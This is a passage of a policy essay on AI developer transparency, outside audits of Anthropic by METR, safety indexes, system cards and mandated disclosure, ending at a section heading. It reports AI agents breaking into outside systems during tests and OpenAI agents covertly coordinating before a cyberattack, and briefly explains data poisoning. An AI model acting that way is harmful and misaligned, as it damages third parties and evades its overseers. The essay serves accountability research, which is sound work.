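In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models, covering February to July. One part deals with misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably catch much of the rest. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

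Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They began work before the October agreement on deeper access. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions.

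METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. Its main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR considered Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the assessment's methods would have revealed a higher risk. METR had also read examples in the internal version that the public version left out, and they led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

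METR, the outside evaluator, agreed that the risk is low, but that agreement relies on the model's limited ability, a reason that will no longer hold as models improve. If METR is right, Anthropic will need better evidence about its safeguards to defend the same rating for a stronger model. Someone who read only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring, with no way to discover the mistake.

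METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a staff survey, which METR considered too small and too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

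On 5 November METR published two more reviews, on AI-assisted research at Anthropic. In the public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate but left a different impression from the private one.

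In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

By then, new publishing terms let Anthropic redact non-public information and let METR disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

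The lightweight October review was published without redactions, while the much deeper November review was published without most of its best evidence. An evaluator who sees more confidential information has more to leave out. The November assessment is therefore independent but hard for readers to check. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts can't offer their own because they can't see it.

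### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators with access to staff also depend on what staff feel free to tell them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about METR. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the dismissals on 2 October and mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

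A week later, OpenAI said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It didn't say which information was involved or what the researchers had done with it.

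The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak said the company told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. They also urged OpenAI in the letter to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

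Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to brief an evaluator can still give it a document without permission, and a company can apply a real confidentiality rule more harshly to people who embarrass it. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three shared. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treats the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators, a question that matters however this case turns out.

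The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That seems likely even if the company acted properly. An employee who doesn't know what they may share will probably tell an evaluator less than the rules allow. The whistleblower clause in California's SB 53 would not obviously help, because it doesn't cover disclosures to METR. A developer that wants evaluators to learn from its staff could write down in advance what staff may share and who can approve sharing anything else.

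### Whether the law should require audits

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the idea regardless of what its rivals did.

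Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR lacks the staff and independence for the job and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take back. Gyges wrote this a month before the six evaluators started work, and their new freedom to publish meets part of the criticism. But the point about authority still holds. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisor after a bad report, an AI company can decline to invite an evaluator back, and only a law would change that.

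No American law yet requires an outsider to test a model. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but only of whether large developers follow their own frameworks and publish what they must. The audit pledge in the White House accord is voluntary, and the EU's code lets developers do without outside evaluators in some cases. A broader duty could have an auditor do any of these jobs, from easiest to hardest:

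1. check that the developer did what its safety framework promised
2. compare the developer's public claims with its internal records
3. repeat the most important tests, or run new ones

Preparing for a review can uncover problems before the reviewer has read anything. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three outside systems during tests. While gathering records to share with METR, it found a batch that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

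One common objection is that there are too few auditors. Six people is a small team for a company the size of Anthropic, but even teams that small would be hard to find if every frontier developer needed one at once. Legislators can delay the start, as Illinois did, and few developers are above the compute thresholds. The shortage is most serious for new tests of dangerous abilities, which take rare expertise to design. Checking whether a team tested the right version of a model on the right date is closer to ordinary audit work, so a legal duty could reasonably start there.

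An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to keep the developer happy, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. METR avoids this by refusing payment for its evaluations, but an industry of auditors can't run on donations. A regulator could instead assign the auditor and recover the cost from developers through a fee. New York and Illinois will already charge large developers to cover the cost of running their schemes, so there will be a way to collect the money.

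Auditors can have social as well as financial ties to developers. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. Applying those rules strictly would worsen the shortage of auditors, at least for some years. METR's published work gives little sign of leniency, since METR has twice told Anthropic that the company's evidence was inadequate. But readers can't know whether a reviewer without these ties would have made more criticisms.

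Some critics think the tests are too immature to audit, and they are partly right. METR ran out of tasks hard enough for Mythos 5, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests of research ability had stopped being useful because its models scored too high. An auditor who declared a model safe on such evidence would give false comfort, and the developer would quote the verdict. Auditors should instead establish what the developer tested, whether it described the results fairly and the limits of what the tests can show. It didn't take a mature science of AI evaluation to notice that a survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". The same blog post describes an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's filters, which an auditor checking whether safeguards were working might have found sooner.

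The remaining worry is that giving auditors deep access makes leaks more likely, because more people would know things that rivals and foreign governments want. Anthropic's reason for its November redactions also concerns safety, because evidence about how to speed up AI research could help less careful developers do it. Companies can limit the risk by controlling where auditors work. Anthropic gave the METR team company hardware and office space, and Illinois will let developers keep sensitive documents on their own premises. But evaluators who use the developer's machines may wonder whether the developer can see what they are looking at.

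An evaluator can publish its conclusions while keeping the evidence confidential, as METR's November terms showed. But under those terms, Anthropic decided what counted as confidential, and METR could only tell readers that something was missing. A law could let a regulator or a judge read the disputed passages and decide whether the public may see them.

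## Why voluntary disclosure is uneven

When the law leaves disclosure up to developers, some publish nearly everything outside researchers ask about and others publish very little. In the latest comparison, which covered 13 companies, IBM scored 95 out of 100 for transparency and xAI scored 14. Both are American companies that faced the same federal rules, so the law does not explain the gap.

### Two indexes

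Those scores come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of a study that began in 2023. Companies could earn one point on each of 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as the five largest sources of licensed data and the computing power used in the final training run. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its size, its safety tests and the outsiders who tested it before release. The other 36 concern how the company distributes the model and how people use it. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six.

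The average score was 41. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses, scored highest, averaging 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Companies disclosed least about their training data, training compute, how people use their models and what effects that use has. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

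The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so the 2025 average reversed most of a large gain. Stricter scoring may explain part of the fall, because the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, and the researchers made several of them harder to satisfy. The share of contacted companies that agreed to send reports also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that helps run the index.

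Some of the fall in scores reflects a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model with 6 × 10^23 operations, but gave no such figure in 2025. The harder indicators applied to every company, yet Amazon lost 2 points and Meta lost 29. Mistral lost 37, though part of that may be because it didn't send a report.

The transparency index can't show whether the disclosed information is true or whether the model is safe. A company could earn points by clearly describing a poor test. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to judging safety. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts used it to grade them. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five scored below 1, with Mistral last at 0.33. For sharing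 information, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B-, and no other company scored above a D+.

These grades rely more on judgement. The experts weighted the 37 indicators as they saw fit, and the institute had to assume that companies' statements were true. It acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that doesn't disclose its good ones. The information-sharing grade also considers whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is a policy position rather than a disclosure.

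Neither index captures much of what companies share in private. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which reviewed 13 organisations, warns that developers increasingly share information privately while their public reporting remains uneven. For example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had exchanged such information, but did not say which companies had shared what.

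The gap is widest among Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch. Nine companies can't have built 857 flagship models, so many of these were presumably minor variants that an American company might not have tested separately either. The companies may also have run tests without publishing them, but nine models with results by launch is still very few for nearly six years of releases.

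### Promises to governments

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, on subjects including red-team tests, the protection of model weights and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that 16 companies had done what they promised. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

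A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Just one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, so a company could have secured its model weights, said nothing about it and still kept that commitment. The study measures how often outsiders can tell that a company kept a promise. It can't show whether the promise changed what the company did, because the company may have been doing the same things before it signed.

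At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, a promise that is much easier to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories. The Future of Life Institute found that two signatories, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026.

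A company can keep this promise with a document that commits it to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. The researchers accept that the standard is hard for a young industry. But a company that combined the best practice of all its peers would have scored 54 per cent, so the limits of current practice don't fully explain the low scores. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and some may do more or less than that.

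According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also each weakened or dropped a pledge to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit. Under its framework, Anthropic would now consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. A study that checks companies against their current promises would miss these changes, because a company can keep a promise it has weakened.

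The White House accord of September included a promise of outside audits. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Outsiders will be able to check quickly whether the companies have done so if the companies name the firms they hire.

### Changes after release

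A company can be open at launch and then change the product without telling anyone. Abraham and Bucknall call this a silent update, which they define as a change that materially affects how a system behaves but has no public notice linking it to a named version and a date. Their August 2026 scorecard covers version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models, and whether outsiders can match a safety result to the product on sale.

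OpenAI scored the most points, one more than Cohere. Cohere had the highest percentage, 62.9% to OpenAI's 62.2%, because two questions comparing a company's chatbot with its service for software developers didn't apply to it. Anthropic scored 20 points and Google 18. Meta came last, but its service was only partly open to inspection at the time, which may have lowered its score.

Eight of the nine developers kept public release notes, but the notes covered launches and price changes far better than changes in model behaviour. Only two developers flagged safety-relevant changes. None of the developers with a consumer chatbot disclosed exactly which version was answering at a given moment.

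OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 is about forty pages long but doesn't specify which dated version of the model OpenAI tested. It gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while software developers use dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Anthropic was the only developer to name a fixed version that customers could also use, but customers still couldn't confirm that they were getting it.

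The gap is technically avoidable. Replicate, a company that runs other developers' models for customers, labels each version with a content hash, a short code calculated from the files that changes if the files do. Someone who noted the code during a test could check months later whether it had changed. They would still have to trust Replicate to report the code honestly, but Replicate could not hide a change to the files without reporting a false code.

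Because the scorecard covers only what outsiders can see, it shows how easily a silent update could go unnoticed, but not how often silent updates happen.

| Study | What it measured | Highest | Lowest | Typical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Public information from 13 companies | IBM, 95 of 100 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Average 41 |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine companies | Anthropic, 2.66 | Mistral, 0.33 | Average 1.27 |
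| Wang and colleagues | White House commitments of 16 companies | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% | Average 53% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% | Median 18% |
| Abraham and Bucknall | Disclosure of changes by nine developers | OpenAI, 23 of 37 | Meta, 8 | Average 16.4 |

The companies' rankings vary greatly by subject. Cohere is near the top for disclosing changes but at the bottom for its safety framework. xAI ties for last on general transparency but is in the middle for disclosing changes, tied with Mistral and DeepSeek. Any explanation of uneven disclosure therefore has to account for differences between subjects as well as between companies.

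### Long cards, late cards and missing cards

Three flagship releases show how much voluntary disclosure varies. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than two hundred pages long. In it, Anthropic compares the model with earlier versions and states that it ran its evaluations on the final released version, although Abraham and Bucknall point out that some figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions.

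Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 before publishing a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that one was "forthcoming", but a week later it still hadn't appeared. Google eventually published the card after people had been using the model for weeks. OpenAI had also published its card for Deep Research, a tool that carries out long research tasks, weeks after launching it.

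xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card at all. Nolan (2025) reported that the company claimed to have evaluated the model internally but gave no details. It has since improved. Its card for Grok 4.1 includes tests of malicious use in several languages and corrects an error in its earlier reporting.

The length of a system card is a poor guide to how candid it is. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. The company had also added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Simula judged that the card made Anthropic's claims sound easier to verify than they were. It also found that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 reported similar declines in safety, so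 it did not consider the underlying problems unique to Anthropic.

A developer can also avoid publishing a card by deciding that a product doesn't need one. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying the model was not a frontier model. In March 2026 it released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day and seems to have published a system card only for the first. One card might reasonably cover both if Pro is the same model using more computing power for each answer, but the extra computing power can make a model more dangerous as well as more useful. California's law had been in force for two months by then, but it also leaves much of this decision to the developer's own framework.

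Products built on a model often lack documentation too. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Only four of the agents had their own system card. A card for the underlying model is not a substitute, because an agent's tools, memory and instructions also affect what it does.

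### Who prompted the incident reports

The break-ins of 2026 tested how companies behave when they have something embarrassing to disclose. Earlier that year, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. California law already required reports of some incidents, so OpenAI presumably meant its own policies. Anthropic had published a procedure for identifying serious incidents and reporting them to the authorities. The institute found no policy on serious incidents from xAI or Mistral.

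OpenAI announced its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, reported new information that the agents had communicated and cooperated before the attack, and said that members of Congress were demanding urgent action. OpenAI published its technical report eight days later. By mid-September, according to Merken and Scarcella, outside researchers had identified more incidents that they alleged involved OpenAI-linked agents.

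Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins after OpenAI's announcement. The January break-in that it found while collecting records for METR went undisclosed for about eight months, and Anthropic seems not to have known about it for most of that time.

In each of these cases, somebody outside the company knew about an incident or was about to look. OpenAI had a victim that could have spoken first, and Anthropic had a rival's example and then an evaluator's request. The UK's AI Security Institute watched Claude Mythos 5 misbehave in one of the institute's tests. The companies deserve some credit, since no law clearly required them to tell the public and both published more than they had to. But the record contains no clear example of a developer finding a break-in unprompted and announcing it promptly. OpenAI disclosed first even though its written policy was weaker than Anthropic's, so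 having a victim probably mattered more than the policy.

### Rivals, lawsuits and attackers

If rivalry causes the secrecy, companies should hide whatever a competitor could copy, and the companies racing for the lead should hide the most. Consistent with the first prediction, training data and training compute are among the subjects on which companies disclose least. According to Stanford CRFM, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Midjourney and Mistral scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. The second prediction fits only partly. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which are not competing to build the most capable model, scored highest, but Mistral and Midjourney scored near the bottom even though they are not leading the race.

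Competition may also explain why some model cards are published late, because launch dates matter commercially and a card takes time to write. It is a weak reason for withholding safety results long after launch, when a competitor would gain little from learning that a model refused 95 per cent of dangerous requests rather than 90.

Companies are secretive about where their training data came from, and copyright suits give them a reason to be. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one case. But companies also withhold figures for training compute, which copyright plaintiffs couldn't use in court. They score poorly on disclosing the properties of their data too, such as its size and mix of languages. Fear of lawsuits probably adds to a secrecy that rivalry would have produced anyway. Since either motive would lead companies to hide their sources, the scores can't show how much each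 contributes.

A developer worried about attackers has reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights and about the details of its most dangerous tests. The very low scores for protecting weights fit this, but security concerns don't fully explain them. Some of the 11 companies that scored zero develop few models of their own and had little to protect, and a company can confirm that it has a programme to detect insider theft without explaining how the programme works. Security can justify redacting part of a biological-weapons test, but not hiding what data workers earn, how much energy training used or which version of a model the company tested.

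### Promises that could be used in court

A company that fears being held to its word is likely to make vague promises and weaken the specific ones it has already made. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Some frameworks had also become less specific over time, and the companies gave no explanation that would let outsiders tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

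Legal risk probably doesn't fully explain the vague wording. The researchers finished this work before California's penalties for breaking a published framework took effect in January 2026, so companies were already writing vaguely when the legal risk was lower. Companies may have anticipated the law or worried about older laws on misleading customers. But the revised pledges mention competitors and don't mention courts, which suggests that rivalry played a part.

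Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. This is evidence against the idea that legal risk also leads companies to publish less overall. The institute's reviewers still found that the frameworks often lacked measurable limits and independent audits. Companies seem to have responded to the laws by writing more while keeping their freedom to decide.

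### Customers, staff and open weights

Customer pressure should lead companies that sell to businesses to disclose more, because a bank or a hospital can ask hard questions before it signs a contract and a person using a free chatbot can't. This is the clearest pattern in the transparency index. The four companies that focus on business customers earned about five times as many points, on average, as the other nine on data, computing power and other inputs. But selling to businesses doesn't guarantee openness, since one of the four, Amazon, ranked only in the middle overall.

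Customers also help explain why a company can score well on one subject and badly on another. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, which need to know when a model will change or disappear because their software depends on it. This may explain its high score on changes. Those customers have less reason to ask what Cohere would do if a model could help build a biological weapon, and its safety framework scored lowest of the 12. IBM came first on general transparency, but Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of how it protected its weights. Companies seem to disclose what customers need for their work and leave out much of what matters to everyone else.

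If staff pressure matters, companies that protect employees who speak up should be more open. Among the nine companies in the safety index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy, and both were among the top three for sharing information. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and a company that is already open might be more likely to publish its whistleblower policy too. Having a policy also doesn't guarantee that managers follow it. The institute's reviewers thought that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their stated policies, and criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from disparaging it.

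Having business customers seems to matter more for disclosure than releasing open weights. The five open-weight developers in the transparency index averaged roughly 50 points, compared with 35 for the eight closed ones. But IBM and AI21 Labs, which sell to businesses, account for the difference with an average of about 81. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, below the average for all 13 companies. Anyone can download and test DeepSeek's weights, which is valuable, but the weights don't show what data the company used or which safety tests it ran.

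### What a common form can do

Without a standard form, each company chooses its own headings and can leave out an awkward subject without a visible gap. If that is a large part of the problem, the same companies should disclose more when given a form, and the transparency index comes close to testing this. Wan and colleagues explain that the 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, but the team gathered only public information in 2023 and asked companies to fill in a report in 2024. In 2024, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company that appeared in both editions disclosed something new.

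Some of the added disclosures took very little effort, such as a statement that the company had used no human labour to create its data. Others, including figures for training compute, were substantial. The companies already had this information, but nobody had asked for it in a way that made it obvious when they didn't answer.

A standard form raises the general level of disclosure but does not reduce the differences between companies. In 2025 the team again asked companies for a standard report, and most declined. The European training summaries have a compulsory template, but OpenAI still left out the list of websites it requires. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card even though its rivals had been publishing cards for years, so a lack of examples does not explain the omission.

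Wan and colleagues attribute most of the spread in scores to how much priority each company gives to transparency. They suggest that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle of the index because they want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. The same explanation fits their system cards. A large developer that publishes nothing gets bad press, as Google and xAI did in 2025, but leaving out the exact version tested draws little criticism outside academic papers.

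### Whether early publishers set the standard

Defenders of voluntary disclosure argue that the scores understate what the first publishers achieved. When one company publishes its danger thresholds, its rivals can no longer claim that this is impossible, and legislators have a working example to copy. There is good evidence for this. A few companies were publishing safety frameworks before any law mentioned them, the Seoul commitments spread the practice, and California and the EU then based their rules on it. The EU also drew on the first transparency index for the AI Act's requirements on general-purpose models, according to the index's researchers.

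Published frameworks had less influence on companies that did not want to write their own. Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had not published a framework after well over a year, though they had at least a dozen to learn from. Meta and xAI expanded theirs as legal deadlines approached, so it is hard to tell how much they were responding to the law rather than to other companies' example.

The weaknesses of the early frameworks also carried over into law. Because each company had written its framework in its own terms, the laws that copied the practice mostly let developers keep setting their own limits. A leading company can lower the standard for others too. One expert on the Future of Life Institute panel thought that Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", because other developers could now point to the most safety-minded company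 in the industry when they made their own promises conditional.

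## The argument for compelling disclosure, and the objections

Some developers publish a good deal about their models without any law requiring it, so the case for compelling disclosure has to show what a legal duty would add. It rests on four premises:

1. Developers hold information that others need in order to judge serious risks.
2. Developers will not release enough of that information unasked.
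3. A legal duty would produce information that is accurate and that people use.
4. The benefit is greater than the cost in trade secrets, security, free speech and paperwork.

All four premises have to hold for the same piece of information. A list of scraped websites might satisfy the second premise but fail the first, because it reveals little about serious risks. A detailed account of how a model helped testers grow a virus might satisfy the first three but still be too dangerous to publish.

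xAI has attacked most of this argument in a lawsuit against AB 2013, California's training-data law, and civil society groups have answered it in court.

### Whether outsiders need the information

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) disputes the first premise, at least for training data. The company argues that consumers care how well a model performs and lack the expertise to judge it from the sources or size of its datasets. It considers reports from developers, or from outside certifiers who test models, far more useful to them.

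A performance test can miss faults that information about the training data would help to find. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gives the example of data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model behaves unsafely in certain circumstances. Testers who never encounter those circumstances will see nothing wrong, but they have a reason to look harder if they know that the developer took data from websites anyone can edit.

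Hattingh also defends disclosing facts before anyone knows why they matter, because people sometimes discover only later that a listed ingredient is toxic. This argument is less persuasive, since it would justify demanding almost anything. It is a better reason to make developers keep records than to make them publish those records.

xAI's objection also concedes something. If outsiders mainly need test reports, the first premise is stronger for evaluation details than for training details. Customers can test a released product themselves, but they can't test a version without safeguards or a model that the company uses only internally. For those, the developer's own results may be the only evidence.

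### Whether companies would publish it anyway

Economic theory offers a serious objection to the second premise. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, sellers will reveal how good their products are even if no law requires it. Suppose three developers' models score 90, 60 and 30 on a trusted safety test, and customers know the three scores but not which model earned which. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each model scores the average, 60. The first developer therefore gains by publishing its 90. Customers then expect the other two to average 45, so the second developer publishes its 60. Only the third developer stays silent, and customers can infer that its model scored 30.

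Market pressure can lead developers to disclose test results voluntarily if customers notice when results are missing, trust the published ones and care about them, and if publishing costs little. A bank choosing software may nearly meet those conditions. But most people who would suffer from an engineered pathogen or a large cyberattack are not the developer's customers, so a company can hide bad test results on those risks without losing many sales.

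Voluntary disclosure has been uneven, which fits this. xAI cites its model card for Grok 4 Fast, dated September 2025, as evidence that it already informs consumers, but it had released Grok 4 two months earlier without a model card.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, defends the second premise on different grounds. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, one of its lawyers objects to AI companies being "the ones deciding what the public gets to know about them". This objection would apply even if companies published much more, because they would still choose what to leave out.

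### Whether a legal duty works

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails. For it to work, lawmakers must ask for the right facts, companies must report them clearly, and readers must notice, understand and act on them. If each stage succeeded 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three would succeed only about 22 per cent of the time. Each new notice also leaves readers with less attention for the existing ones. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that legislators like disclosure because it costs the government little and looks like action, so it can take the place of a more effective rule.

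Drinking water is one of the better counterexamples. Since the late 1990s, US water suppliers have had to report contaminants and violations to their customers every year, and the larger ones must mail the report. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts and estimated that the requirement cut total violations at the larger utilities by 30 to 44 per cent, and the more severe health violations by 40 to 57 per cent. Competition for customers doesn't explain the result, because few households can switch to another water supplier. Managers probably wanted to avoid having to report violations to all their customers.

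Restaurant hygiene grades show how easily such evidence can mislead. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurant windows. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent, and their study became a standard argument for disclosure. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the data and traced the apparent health benefit to an earlier salmonella outbreak that had been especially severe in southern California. The higher inspection scores alone prove little, because inspectors may become reluctant to give a bad grade that everyone will see.

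There is less evidence for AI. In a paper that Ho also co-wrote, Raman and colleagues cite a few cases in which published audits changed what companies or agencies did. Some police forces, for example, suspended or changed crime-prediction systems after audits found racial disparities and the public objected. But outside audits differ from a developer's reports about itself. Raman and colleagues also warn that disclosure is "no guarantee of accountability" and can do harm if it exposes sensitive information.

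The law behind the water reports set a limit for each contaminant, so it was clear what counted as a violation, and state officials could check the readings. Most AI disclosures, such as a developer's general account of its "approach" to testing, have neither a set limit nor results that officials can check. A law would come closer to the water reports if it required developers to disclose the exact version tested, its score, and the score that would count as dangerous.

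Ben-Shahar and Schneider write mainly about ordinary people facing unfamiliar decisions, such as borrowers choosing a mortgage. Their criticism therefore applies strongly to AB 2013, which California has defended as helping consumers, but much less to the model reports that EU officials receive, because reading those reports is part of their job.

Supporters of AB 2013 reply that some consumers do have specific questions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, mentions parents who want to know whether a chatbot's training data included datasets known to contain child sexual abuse material. It also mentions financial advisers who must be able to justify the tools they use. It compares the law to an ingredient label. These people would probably use a good answer, but a developer that names no datasets hasn't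 answered the parents' question.

Some safety advocates doubt the third premise for a different reason. They think that nobody who reads the disclosures may have the power to act on them. An official who reads an alarming report but can't delay the release can only object. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines an approval system in which developers would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, much as drug companies do. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Approval would require disclosure too, so this objection supports going beyond disclosure rules rather than leaving developers alone.

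### The claim that California is taking trade secrets

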